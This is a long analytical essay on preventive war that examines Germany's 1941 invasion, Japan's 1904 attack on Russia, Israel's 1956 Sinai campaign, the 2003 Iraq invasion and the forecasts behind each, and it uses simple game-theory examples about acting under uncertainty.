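Soviet behaviour does little to support the claim of self-defence. The Soviet Union delivered grain and oil to Germany until the night of the invasion, and Stalin forbade his commanders to do anything that might provoke an attack. Some German officers did fear a Soviet strike if Germany became more deeply committed against Britain. But few historians believe that Stalin meant to attack in 1941, though an attack in later years is harder to rule out.

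The window explains the timing better. Hitler expected the United States to enter the war by 1942 and wanted to finish with the Soviet Union first. In July 1940 he told his generals that defeating Russia would remove Britain's last hope. A window also helps explain his declaration of war on the United States in December 1941, for which his ideology gave no obvious reason. According to Van Evera, Hitler thought war with America was coming anyway and wanted to attack its shipping before its defences were ready.

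Counting how many of these wars each theory predicts overlooks how much one cause depended on the other. Hitler's contempt for Slavs and communists made it easier for him to believe that the Soviet state would collapse, which raised his estimate of Germany's chances if it attacked soon. His ideology also made the window matter, because British and French rearmament was dangerous mainly to a Germany that intended to conquer its neighbours.

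### Whether restraint would have prevented the response

Almost every buildup responds to something, so critics can too easily call a window self-created. The charge could fit Iraq's nuclear work after Israel's strike in 1981, or Chinese chipmaking under American export controls. To make it stick, they need evidence that the rival would have acted differently if the state had held back. Useful evidence would include:

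- the rival's spending or trade policy before the state acted;
- private papers in which the rival's officials explain the response to one another;
- earlier occasions when the rival considered the same measure and rejected it;
- offers to reverse the measure if the state changed course;
- other dangers that might have produced the same response anyway.

The last item most often weakens the charge. The test gives mixed results when applied to the main responses that Germany and Japan faced.

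| Response | Evidence that restraint would have prevented it | Evidence that it would have come anyway | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American oil embargo, 1941 | Roosevelt had kept oil flowing for fear of driving Japan into the Dutch East Indies, and made the embargo depend on Japan staying in Indochina | Some American officials had wanted an embargo since 1940 | Very probably preventable |
| American naval expansion, 1938–40 | The smaller increase followed the invasion of China | The larger one followed the fall of France | Mostly not in Japan's control |
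| British and French rearmament | British planners named Germany as the main long-term danger in 1934, and British spending had been low until then | Italy and Japan also worried Britain | Largely preventable |
| Soviet rearmament | Spending rose much faster after 1938 | Stalin's arms drive began before Hitler took power, and Japan was also a threat | Only partly preventable |

Restraint also has to come early enough. If Germany had stopped arming in 1935, Britain would probably have spent much less on arms. But by the summer of 1939, Hitler had promised at Munich to make no more territorial claims and had then occupied Prague. Britain had no reason to believe another promise and would not have stopped building aircraft in response to one. Because Germany had given Britain reason to distrust its promises, even a sincere offer might not have stopped Germany's decline.

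## Japan in 1904 and Israel in 1956: two attacks that succeeded in battle

Germany and Japan lost the wars they began between 1939 and 1941, but other states have won by attacking before they expected to grow weaker relative to an enemy. Japan did so against Russia in 1904–5 and Israel against Egypt in 1956, and both faced a real change in the balance of forces. They are the strongest cases for the view that leaders can judge such a change correctly and gain by fighting, though Japan's case is much better than Israel's.

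### What Japan feared in 1904

Russia occupied Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in 1900. In 1902 it agreed to withdraw in three stages, but it stopped after the first. Japan wanted to control neighbouring Korea, and in the summer of 1903 it offered to recognise Russia's interests in Manchuria if Russia recognised Japan's in Korea. Russia wanted a neutral zone in northern Korea, and it replied slowly while its forces in the region grew.

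Levy, following the historian Ian Nish, lists three Russian projects that worried Japan: completing the Trans-Siberian Railway, enlarging the Far Eastern fleet, and fortifying Port Arthur, Russia's naval base in southern Manchuria. The railway had a single track over 5,000 miles long and a gap at Lake Baikal, which troops had to cross by ferry or, in winter, over the ice. Russian engineers closed the gap in September 1904.

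The approximate balance at the start of 1904 shows why Japan's leaders wanted to act quickly.

| | Japan | Russia in the Far East | What Russia could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 270,000 in the first line once mobilised | 100,000, plus railway guards | Much of an army of over a million, as fast as the railway could carry it |
| Battleships | 6 | 7 | 5 new ones nearing completion in the Baltic, and some older ships |
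| Armoured cruisers | 6, with 2 more on the way | 4 | Very few modern ones |

Japan had ordered two more battleships from British yards, but they would not be ready until 1906. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan’s Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, Japan assumed that Russia's Baltic fleet could not reach Port Arthur before October 1904. Attacking in February gave it eight months to deal with the Russian ships already there.

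The main Baltic force left port only in October 1904 and reached Japanese waters in May 1905, seven months after the earliest date Japan had considered possible. Japan needed the extra time because its surprise attack had damaged the Port Arthur squadron without destroying it, and in May 1904 mines sank two of Japan's six battleships in one day. Most of the Russian squadron was still afloat in October, and Japanese army guns did not sink it until December. If the Baltic fleet had arrived by the earliest date, Japan's four remaining battleships would have faced both Russian fleets. Japan's leaders were right that Russia was about to become much stronger, but they overestimated how quickly they could win.

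### Why Russia did not offer more

Philip Streich and Jack Levy (2016), in *Information, Commitment, and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905*, compare two explanations for the failure of the talks, poor information (each government misjudged the other's strength or willingness to fight) and the commitment problem. They find that the two governments did disagree about their relative strength and resolve, but conclude that the commitment problem did more to cause the war. Russia was growing stronger in the region, and Japan had little reason to trust promises about Korea from a government that had just broken one about Manchuria.

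This explains why Japan distrusted a settlement better than it explains why Russia offered so little. Japan's army put its chances of winning at about even. In the two-period example, such odds never justify fighting a rival that concedes as much as it can, so Russia could have made peace the better choice for Japan by offering enough. But Tsar Nicholas II and many of his advisers doubted that Japan would dare to attack a great power, so they saw no need to offer that much. Poor information therefore seems to have mattered more than Streich and Levy allow. Haste also mattered, because Russia's last reply, which made some concessions, reached its envoy in Tokyo only after Japan had broken off relations.

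It is less certain how Russia would have used its growing strength. The war minister, Alexei Kuropatkin, was so worried about war that in late 1903 he proposed giving up Port Arthur and southern Manchuria. Other men close to the tsar had a timber concession on the Korean border and wanted to expand there. A stronger Russia would probably have pushed Japan out of much of Korea, but there is little sign that it meant to attack Japan itself.

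### What Japan won and how close it came to exhaustion

*The Russo-Japanese War* (Sprance, 2004) describes Japan at the end of the war as a victorious imperial power on the rise. In the Treaty of Portsmouth of September 1905, Russia accepted Japan's dominance in Korea and handed over its lease on Port Arthur, the railway in southern Manchuria and the southern half of Sakhalin.

More than 80,000 Japanese soldiers and sailors died in the war, which cost about 1.7 billion yen, nearly seven times what the government had spent in the year before it began. Foreign loans covered roughly two-fifths of the cost, so Japan's ability to keep fighting depended on bankers in London and New York.

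By the spring of 1905 the Japanese army could do little more. It had won the battle of Mukden in March, with more than a quarter of a million men on each side, but the Russians retreated in fair order and kept receiving reinforcements. Japanese planners had underestimated how much the railway could carry. Aritomo Yamagata, the army's chief of staff, warned the government that Russia still had strong forces at home while Japan had used all of its own. After destroying the Baltic fleet at Tsushima in May, Japan asked President Theodore Roosevelt to mediate. It settled without the indemnity it wanted, and crowds in Tokyo rioted over the terms.

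Japan had prepared for such an ending by sending an envoy to the United States in February 1904 to win over Roosevelt and the American public. Japan's 1902 alliance with Britain also discouraged France from helping Russia, because Britain had promised to fight if a second power joined the war against Japan. In 1941 Japan had no comparable plan for ending the war it started.

But Japan also needed luck. Revolution broke out in Russia in January 1905, which gave the tsar a strong reason to make peace while his army in Manchuria was still growing. Without the revolution, Russia could probably have fought for another year, and Japan might not have been able to.

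The war did not permanently stop Russia from growing stronger in the region. Russia laid a second track on much of the railway and built a new line to the Pacific through its own territory. But in 1907 it agreed to divide Manchuria into Russian and Japanese spheres, and it turned its attention to Europe. Japan kept Korea and Port Arthur until 1945. Its gains lasted because Russia chose not to challenge Japan again, even after recovering much of its ability to do so.

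### The Czech arms deal and how fast Egypt absorbed it

In September 1955 Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, announced that Czechoslovakia would supply his army with Soviet weapons. The deal, which ended a long lull in the region's arms race, was worth more than $83 million according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Egyptian Czech Arms Deal*. Moshe Dayan, Israel's chief of staff, later listed 230 tanks, 200 armoured troop carriers, 100 self-propelled guns, about 500 artillery pieces and almost 200 aircraft, as well as warships.

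Dayan recalled that his staff expected Egypt to need six to eight months to absorb most of the weapons, and so thought it might attack between late spring and late summer 1956. American intelligence agencies expected the process to take longer. They judged in the U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate* of October 1955 that Egypt would gain clear superiority in combat aircraft and reduce Israel's lead in tanks. But they expected Egyptian units to need at least a year after delivery to use most of the equipment effectively, even with large training missions. Until then, they thought, Israel would almost certainly win a war against all its Arab neighbours.

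Egypt did not attack that summer, and its army was having more trouble than Dayan's forecast assumed. Laron (2009), in *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win*, used Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptians were struggling to absorb the weapons. He also found that Israeli intelligence analysts still considered Egypt's army no match for Israel's after the deal. These records come from both sides and were not written to justify a war, so they are good evidence that Israel did not face an imminent attack.

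They are weaker evidence against a preventive motive, because a state that wants to fight while it is ahead has to believe that it is still ahead. Israel's leaders could accept their analysts' view and still worry about losing the lead by 1958 or 1960, especially since the American agencies thought that Israel could not pay for a long arms race from its own resources.

The same agencies doubted that Egypt had bought the weapons mainly to attack Israel. They pointed to low morale in the Egyptian army, Egypt's wish to stay independent of both Cold War blocs and its fear of Israeli raids. They expected Egypt to have some interest in another war in the longer run, but thought respect for Israel's army and fear of Western sanctions would probably deter it.

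Israel had given Egypt some reason to arm. In February 1955 its troops raided the Egyptian-controlled Gaza Strip and killed thirty-four Egyptian soldiers by Egypt's account. Nasser said the raid had forced him to turn to the Soviet bloc. Israeli scholars have replied that the arms talks began in 1953 and produced a deal in mid-February, before the raid. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Laron 2007) rejects both accounts, arguing that Egypt had sought communist arms for years but began serious negotiations only in April 1955, after the raid. Nasser also feared that Britain and the United States were trying to isolate him through the Baghdad Pact, a new alliance of pro-Western states. Israel therefore probably hastened the deal, but it cannot be shown to have caused it.

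### Why Israel attacked in October 1956

Soon after the arms deal, Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion told Dayan to prepare for war the following summer. TIME reported that Foreign Minister Moshe Sharett publicly denied that Israel was considering a preventive war. Sharett did oppose one, and in December 1955 the cabinet rejected a plan to seize the Straits of Tiran, where Egypt was blocking ships bound for Israel's southern port.

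In June 1956 France agreed to sell Israel about 72 Mystère jet fighters and 200 AMX tanks, which offset much of the Czech deal. In July Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal, whose main owners were British and French, and Britain and France decided to use force against him. In October they met Israeli leaders secretly at Sèvres, near Paris. They agreed that Israel would attack first, giving Britain and France a pretext to intervene. In return, Britain and France would destroy Egypt's air force and help protect Israeli cities from bombing.

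By then Israel had less reason to think its window was closing than it had a year earlier, because it had found an arms supplier. But it had a much better opportunity to attack, alongside Britain and France, and that opportunity would not last. Ben-Gurion probably would not have attacked without them, because he greatly feared air raids on Israeli cities.

Levy and Gochal's *Democracy and Preventive War* (2001) studied the decision as a case of preventive war by a democracy, which bears on the claim in Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that no democracy has ever started such a war. They found that the arms deal gave Israel a strong preventive motive, which grew because its leaders thought another war was inevitable and had failed to obtain arms from France or the United States. But Levy also uses 1956 as an example of a war that required several separate conditions,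 and he considers it misleading to call such a war simply preventive. His caution is sensible, since Israel's arms shortage had eased before it attacked.

Domestic politics may also have mattered. Laron's *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) traces the decision partly to an economic crisis that followed mass immigration between 1948 and 1951. He argues that Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army each came to see war as a way to advance their own aims. He dates this coalition from 1953, so fear of the Czech weapons cannot have created it, though that fear may have won over others.

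### What the 1956 war changed

Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French aircraft joined in two days later. By 5 November, British and French troops were landing at the canal as Israel finished conquering the Sinai Peninsula (Golani, 2010, *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*). About 200 Israeli soldiers died.

Israel could not keep the territory. US President Dwight Eisenhower publicly pressed for a full withdrawal, and in February 1957 his secretary of state threatened sanctions through the United Nations, according to the Washington Institute. Israel withdrew the following month. The Soviet Union replaced Egypt's lost weapons, and by the spring of 1967 Egypt had about 900 tanks in Sinai, almost four times as many as it had bought in the Czech deal.

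Israel gained ten years in which its ships used the Straits of Tiran, UN troops guarded the border and France supplied it with arms. The journal Azure counts the opening of the straits and the French alliance among the war's benefits, but also quotes the historian Avi Shlaim, who thinks siding with colonial powers against Arab nationalism did Israel serious harm. French support might have continued without a war. The benefits that depended on Egypt ended in May 1967, when Nasser expelled the UN troops and closed the straits again. Israel soon launched a largely preemptive attack and again won easily, so Egypt had not overtaken it, despite having far more weapons than in 1956.

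Israel's withdrawal and Egypt's rearmament support Van Evera's verdict that Israel's window was too small, but that verdict depends on Israel's aims. If Israel wanted only open straits and a quieter border, the attack looks like a success, since it ensured a decade of both with about 200 Israelis killed. It failed if the aim was to remove Nasser or permanently cripple his army. Evidence from before the war also casts doubt on the window, because Egypt was gaining strength more slowly than Israel's planners expected and Israel had found another way to keep up.

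### Why one success lasted longer

| Question | Japan, 1904 | Israel, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Was power shifting? | Yes, on land and at sea | Yes in weapons, though French sales offset much of it |
| As far and fast as believed? | Nearly as far, but the fleet came later than feared | No, Egypt absorbed the weapons slowly |
| Would the rival have exploited it? | Probably, in Korea | Possibly, after some years |
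| Had the state caused it? | Partly, since Russia's naval programme of 1898 answered Japan's own | Partly, through the Gaza raid |
| Could force stop it at an acceptable cost? | For a generation, at a very high cost and with luck | Only briefly, at a low military cost |

Both states also had possible alternatives to war. Russia might have satisfied Japan with a better offer on Korea. For Israel, the American agencies thought a clear U.S. promise to stop any aggressor, by force if necessary, would almost certainly prevent another war. Israel's leaders could not choose this remedy by themselves, and they did not get the security guarantee they asked for.

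Japan's forecast was better than Israel's, partly because its planners could check their deadline. They could count the battleships in Baltic shipyards and measure the gap in the railway, whereas Israel had to guess how quickly Egyptian crews would learn to use unfamiliar weapons. But a checkable deadline cannot explain why Japan won, because in 1941 its planners had an even clearer one in their shrinking oil stocks, and Japan lost disastrously.

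Another possible reason is that Japan had a limited aim. It wanted Korea and a Russian retreat from southern Manchuria, and could achieve both without conquering Russia. But Japan also hoped to fight a limited war in 1941, and the United States refused to keep it limited. A limited aim helps only if the rival chooses to give up what the attacker wants rather than keep fighting, as Russia did once it faced a revolution at home.

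Israel wanted more from the 1956 war than it gained. Bass writes in *A Surprise Out of Zion?* that Israel was determined to overthrow Nasser, and Quillette (2026) counts the war among three that Israel planned as attempts to rearrange the regional order. At Sèvres, Ben-Gurion suggested dividing up Jordan and taking part of Lebanon, before the French returned the discussion to Egypt. The war stayed small largely because Eisenhower stopped it.

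## Iraq in 2003: a weapons programme that had stopped

Iraq was not building a nuclear weapon when the United States, Britain and several allies invaded it on 20 March 2003. President George W. Bush's government feared that Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, would soon have a bomb, and that nobody could then safely remove him or stop him from threatening his neighbours. American investigators who searched the country afterwards concluded that he had ended his nuclear programme in 1991. Russia in 1904 and Egypt in 1956, by contrast, were adding to their forces when Japan and Israel attacked them.

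The Americans therefore got the first of the five questions wrong, because power was not shifting the way they feared. Their mistake is unusually well documented because the forecast is now largely public, investigators could go anywhere in Iraq, and both governments held inquiries.

### What the American agencies forecast

In September 2002, while Congress debated going to war, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of joint assessment that American intelligence agencies write. The agencies had never written one on Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry. They finished this one within a few weeks.

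Most US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had been rebuilding its nuclear programme since about December 1998, when UN inspectors left. They thought Iraq had no nuclear weapon yet and too little highly enriched uranium or plutonium to make one. According to *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), how soon Iraq could build its first bomb depended on how it got this material.

| Where Iraq got the material | What else had to happen | First bomb |
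|---|---|---|
| Abroad | Little | Several months to a year after Iraq got it |
| Its own enrichment plant | Iraq had to obtain equipment and learn to run it | 2007 to 2009 |
| Its own plant, built quickly | Iraq had to get suitable tubes in 2002 and already have everything else it needed | 2005 to 2007, judged much less likely |

The agencies had only moderate confidence in the forecast that Iraq could have a bomb between 2007 and 2009. Even by the fastest domestic route, Iraq could not have one for more than two years.

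The main evidence for a domestic programme was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to separate the kind of uranium a bomb needs. The Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear engineers, thought the tubes were probably for something else, although it agreed Iraq was rebuilding its programme.

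The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq had an organised effort to build a bomb, so it refused to predict when Iraq might have one. It thought the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were most likely for artillery rockets, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

The agencies also judged that Saddam was avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for fear of giving it a stronger reason for war. But they thought he would probably attempt such attacks if he believed an invasion was about to destroy his regime. By their forecast, invading Iraq was more likely than leaving Saddam in power to provoke an attack on American soil.

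### What Iraq had been doing

After the invasion, the United States sent the Iraq Survey Group, a large team of weapons experts and intelligence officers, to search for the weapons. In *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the group reported that it had found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, and that Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily decayed. It also concluded that Iraq had wanted the tubes for 81-millimetre rockets, as the State Department's analysts had suspected.

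Saddam was still interested in such weapons. Several senior Iraqis told the investigators they assumed he would restart the nuclear programme once UN sanctions ended, mainly to counter Iran. His government had stopped its former nuclear scientists from leaving the country and raised their pay. But he had no written plan, and much of the evidence about his intentions came from prisoners who feared prosecution. The evidence that the programme had stopped is much stronger than the evidence about whether or when it would have restarted.

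The best defence of the war is that a real window would have opened later. The Survey Group thought Iraq had been close to escaping sanctions in practice by the end of 1999, and its head, Charles Duelfer, described the sanctions as "in free fall" by 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times (2004). If sanctions had collapsed, Saddam would have had the money and the freedom to try again.

In 1997 American nuclear analysts estimated that Iraq would need five to seven years to produce enough material for a bomb, even with some foreign help. If Iraq had started in 2004, by that estimate it would have had the material between 2009 and 2011, and probably later because its skills had decayed so far. The United States could have watched for a new programme and attacked if one appeared. By late 2002, the threat of invasion had also brought inspectors back and made the end of sanctions much less likely.

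### How the forecast went wrong

In 2005 a presidential commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman told Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments on Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported. Some of these errors came from poor evidence. The agencies had very few sources inside Iraq after the inspectors left. The main source on Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories, an informant codenamed Curveball, had made up his story, and documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger were forged.

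OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005) reproduces the commission's finding that the agencies' nuclear judgment stemmed chiefly from their mistake about what the tubes were for. As late as December 2000, the agencies had seen no sign of major steps to rebuild the programme, but they changed their minds after learning of the tubes in 2001. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Army experts who should have noticed this advised instead that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets.

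Analysts' assumptions made it harder to catch such mistakes. In 1990 they had expected Iraq to take until the late 1990s to build a bomb, but they learned after the 1991 Gulf War that it had been much closer. They were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. German leaders had similarly underestimated Russia in 1905 and then overestimated it in 1914.

Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, so analysts assumed it was still hiding something. When Iraq said the aluminium tubes were for rockets, they treated this as a cover story, so even evidence against a nuclear programme seemed to confirm one. The commission thought the initial suspicion reasonable, but found that it had become a presumption that almost no evidence could overturn. Analysts seem never to have seriously considered whether Saddam had suspended his programmes until sanctions ended.

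The public heard a more confident version. Three days after completing the secret estimate, the government published an unclassified paper whose main judgments were almost identical, according to the Senate inquiry's chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*. In the secret version, the agencies had written that they *judged* they were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts, but *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the public version, stated flatly that "Baghdad hides large portions" of them. It also omitted the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key points.

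Politicians went further than the public paper. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), senior American officials spoke as if no expert disagreed when they first discussed the tubes publicly in September 2002. British Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote in the foreword to a government dossier that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still trying to develop nuclear weapons. The Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the war concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with a certainty the intelligence did not justify.

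The Robb–Silberman commission found no evidence that politicians had pressured analysts to change their judgments, but it had no authority to examine how politicians used those judgments. The agencies made the errors in the estimate, and political leaders hid how uncertain it was.

### Why a state might attack without proof

In *Known Unknowns*, the political scientists Debs and Monteiro explain how even an honest and careful government might attack a state that had already disarmed. In their model, the weaker state chooses whether to cause a shift in power, whereas in Fearon's and Powell's models of the commitment problem, power shifts whatever the two states do. The weaker state has to pay for a weapons programme now and gains nothing until the weapon is ready.

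Suppose first that the stronger state can see everything its rival does. If a finished weapon would hurt it more than a preventive war would, it will attack as soon as work on the weapon begins. The rival knows this and never starts. If the war would hurt more than the weapon, the rival arms and the stronger state accepts this. Neither case leads to war, however large the shift in power would be.

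If the rival can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before anyone notices, because once it has the weapon, attacking it would be too dangerous. The stronger state knows this but can't tell whether the rival is arming, so it may attack on suspicion alone.

An illustrative example, much simpler than the published model, shows why such attacks often hit states that are not arming. The stronger state would lose 50 if its rival got a bomb. It would lose 10 by fighting a preventive war, which would end any programme. The rival would gain 10 from a bomb but would have to give up 6 to run a secret programme. War hurts the rival equally whether or not it is arming.

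If the rival never armed, the stronger state would have no reason to attack, and the rival could then arm safely. But the stronger state would always attack a rival that always armed, and the rival's spending would be wasted. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably. The rival arms 20 per cent of the time, which makes the expected loss from waiting 10, the same as the loss from war. The stronger state attacks 40 per cent of the time, which leaves the rival a 60 per cent chance of getting its bomb, just enough to justify the 6 it spends.

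Because the stronger state can't tell whether its rival is arming, 80 per cent of its wars are against a rival that was not. The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change one number at a time.

| Cost of war to the stronger state | Chance that war ends a programme | How often the rival arms | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 60% |
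| 20 | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The share of attacks that are mistaken is highest when war would be effective and bring the stronger state few losses. The prospect of such a war deters most rivals from arming, but it also makes the stronger state willing to attack on weaker suspicion. These percentages don't show how often wars happen, which also depends on how much the rival wants a bomb.

Debs and Monteiro think Iraq fits this pattern. The United States had beaten Iraq easily in 1991 and expected to do so again, with far less loss and expense than deterring or removing a nuclear-armed Saddam would involve. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 then made American leaders doubt that their agencies would notice a threat in time. The Survey Group's findings also fit, since it attributed Iraq's decision not to resume making chemical weapons either to a wish to end sanctions or to fear of an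 attack if they were discovered. If so, pressure had worked, but the United States could not tell.

The model also helps explain why the United States did not attack North Korea, whose nuclear programme was real. North Korea could have bombarded Seoul with artillery, so a war there would have been much more destructive. Debs and Monteiro add that a North Korean bomb would have changed less than an Iraqi one, because the United States already had few options against North Korea. This second reason is weaker, since a bomb that could eventually reach American cities would be a large change. The likely destruction seems enough to explain why the United States attacked Iraq but not North Korea.

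### Whether leaders reasoned this carefully

David Lake, another political scientist, thinks sound reasoning played a smaller part in the war. In an article published before theirs, he argued that poor information and commitment problems always exist between rivals, so they can't explain why some pairs of states fight and others don't. In his account, both sides deceived themselves. The Americans ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes and did not examine closely what the war would cost. Saddam misjudged how determined the United States was, and sent confusing signals because he was also trying to impress Iran and his enemies at home.

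Debs and Monteiro replied that although such problems are always present, their severity can change, as it did after the attacks of 2001. They also noted that Saddam had addressed several audiences for more than a decade without provoking an invasion. The second point is a weak objection to Lake, because a harmless habit could become disastrous once the United States lost patience, much as a constant shortage of information did in their own theory.

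Lake answered that American leaders were convinced that Iraq was developing forbidden weapons, so a model about uncertainty doesn't describe their thinking. He also argued that their failure to estimate the cost of governing Iraq was not rational.

The records partly support both. The agencies had only moderate confidence in their nuclear forecast, and two departments disagreed about the central evidence, so there was plenty of uncertainty within the government. But in August 2002 Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly that there was "no doubt" that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction, and warned that the return of inspectors might give false comfort. He may have been exaggerating to win support. If he meant it, he had stopped weighing the possibility that Iraq had disarmed.

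Debs and Monteiro describe the invasion as a clear application of the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Cheney, under which the United States should treat an unlikely catastrophe as certain. But careful reasoning about risk requires multiplying the size of a danger by its probability. In the example, a bomb is five times as bad as a war, so war makes sense only if the chance that the rival is arming exceeds 20 per cent. A 1 per cent chance would justify war only if the bomb were more than a hundred times as bad. A government that treats 1 per cent as certainty has skipped this calculation, so the model can't be used to show that it reasoned well.

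### Why Iraq did not prove that it had disarmed

Saddam's choices added to the uncertainty. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed the chemical weapons it had not declared to inspectors, and kept too few records for anyone to check the quantities. It kept hiding its biological programme until 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then admitted much more, but the admissions made inspectors more suspicious and their inspections more intrusive.

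He also had reasons to leave some doubt. He believed chemical weapons had saved his regime in the war with Iran in the 1980s and had helped to keep American forces from marching on Baghdad in 1991. Admitting that he had nothing left might have invited an Iranian attack or a revolt. He seems to have thought an American invasion was less likely than either, because he hoped Russia or France would prevent one and heavy casualties would turn Americans against the war.

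Saddam also could not be sure that honesty would save him. The United States had officially supported his removal since 1998, and American leaders had suggested that sanctions would last as long as he stayed in power. This gave the United States a commitment problem of its own. The threat of attack can persuade a state to disarm only if that state expects to be safer afterwards, and the United States could not easily promise to leave a disarmed Saddam in power.

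Even complete cooperation would not have proved that Iraq had no weapons, so Saddam could never have met the American demand for incontrovertible evidence. After the war the Survey Group could search anywhere in occupied Iraq and question captured officials and weapons scientists. Even so, RFE/RL reported, Duelfer told the Senate that he believed no leftover weapons existed but could not definitively answer some questions about them.

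Inspectors could, however, learn much more about the nuclear programme than about the others. A laboratory for growing anthrax can fit inside an ordinary building. The American agencies themselves estimated that Iraq would have needed about 25,000 centrifuges made from the tubes to enrich enough uranium for two bombs a year. A plant that size would have been very hard to hide, as would the imports and specialists it required.

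Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the UN Security Council that his inspectors had visited 141 sites and found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. They had found nothing to contradict Iraq's claim that the tubes were for rockets, and had established that the Niger documents were not authentic.

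Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, was less positive. Iraq's declaration of December 2002 had contained little new information, and Iraq still could not account for some of its old stocks. But it had begun to destroy missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and was cooperating more actively. Blix estimated that the remaining work would take months, not weeks or years. The inspectors left on 18 March because the invasion was about to begin.

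### Whether prevention was the real motive

Many critics doubt that Bush invaded to stop an Iraqi bomb. Some of his officials had wanted to remove Saddam long before 2001, and hoped that a democratic Iraq would transform the Middle East. Some critics point to oil, or to a wish to demonstrate American power. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the main reason because it was the one everyone could agree on. According to the minutes of a London meeting in July 2002, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service thought the Americans were fixing the intelligence around a policy they had already chosen.

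The events of March 2003 strengthen this objection. A government worried mainly about a nuclear programme should have become less eager for war after ElBaradei's report, but the American timetable didn't change. In his final ultimatum, Bush told Saddam to leave Iraq within 48 hours and did not offer to spare him if he disarmed. A defender could reply that only regime change would have removed the danger permanently, since Saddam might have rearmed later. That reply is consistent with a preventive motive, but it makes the state of Iraq's weapons in 2003 almost irrelevant.

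Fear of the weapons and a wish to remake the region probably reinforced each other. The people who most wanted Saddam gone had little reason to question intelligence that helped their case. Under Levy's definition, the invasion counts as a preventive war only if prevention was the main motive, and the evidence doesn't settle whether it was. But the forecast mattered, because without it the votes in Congress and the British Parliament would have been much harder to win.

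### What more inspection time would have been worth

The absence of weapons in Iraq doesn't by itself show that American leaders reasoned badly. In the illustrative example, a state that estimates every number correctly still attacks rivals that aren't arming, because it can't see which ones are. It matters more that American leaders could have learned much more at little risk before deciding.

The earlier costs, 50 for a bomb and 10 for a war, illustrate the value of inspections. If a government puts the chance of a secret programme at 60 per cent, waiting without inspections has an expected cost of 30, so war looks much better. Suppose that inspectors, given six more months, would find an existing programme 90 per cent of the time. If they found nothing, the chance of a programme would fall to about 13 per cent, too low to justify war.

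| Cost of war | Expected cost of fighting now | Expected cost of inspecting first | Value of inspecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 19.2 | 10.8 |

In the first row, inspecting first leads to war 54 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 5.4, and inspectors miss a real programme 6 per cent of the time, for an expected loss of 3. A government could therefore accept a delay that adds a loss of up to 1.6. If the loss from war were 30, it could accept a delay almost seven times as harmful. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that leaders who underestimate the losses from a war will also underestimate the value of checking whether it is necessary.

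American leaders underestimated how expensive and deadly the war would be. At the end of 2002 the White House budget director suggested that it might cost 50 to 60 billion dollars. The United States eventually spent more than 800 billion and lost nearly 4,500 soldiers, and the invasion and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Several government studies had warned before the war that the occupation of Iraq would be long and difficult, though nobody could have predicted these figures exactly.

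Delay had drawbacks too. Saddam had let the inspectors in because an army was gathering on his border, and the United States could not keep it there indefinitely. The approaching summer heat would also have made fighting harder. But inspections could be useful without proving that every old shell was gone. They only had to show whether Iraq was building the plant that the agencies had forecast, and inspectors had already made good progress on that.

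Smuggled nuclear material was the only way Iraq might have built a bomb before inspectors finished their work. The agencies had no evidence that Iraq had any, and an invading army would also have had trouble finding a hidden supply. The agencies estimated that Iraq would need at least two years to build a bomb without smuggled material, so Bush could have waited until the autumn of 2003 and still had time to attack if inspectors found a programme.

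## Strikes on nuclear programmes: Iraq in 1981 and Iran since 2025

A government that fears a rival's nuclear programme can bomb its reactors and factories instead of invading, as Israel did to Iraq in June 1981 and Israel and the United States did to Iran in June 2025. Such a strike leaves the rival's rulers in place, and the attacker spends far less money and loses far fewer soldiers than the United States did in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the rival keeps most of its scientists and has another reason to want a nuclear weapon.

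The attackers in both cases relied on two kinds of forecast that are easy to confuse. A capability estimate is the time a state would need to build a bomb once it decided to. An intention estimate is a judgement of whether it has decided to, or is likely to. A state described as "three months from a bomb" would need three months to build one after deciding to, but it can stay in that position for years and may never decide to build one.

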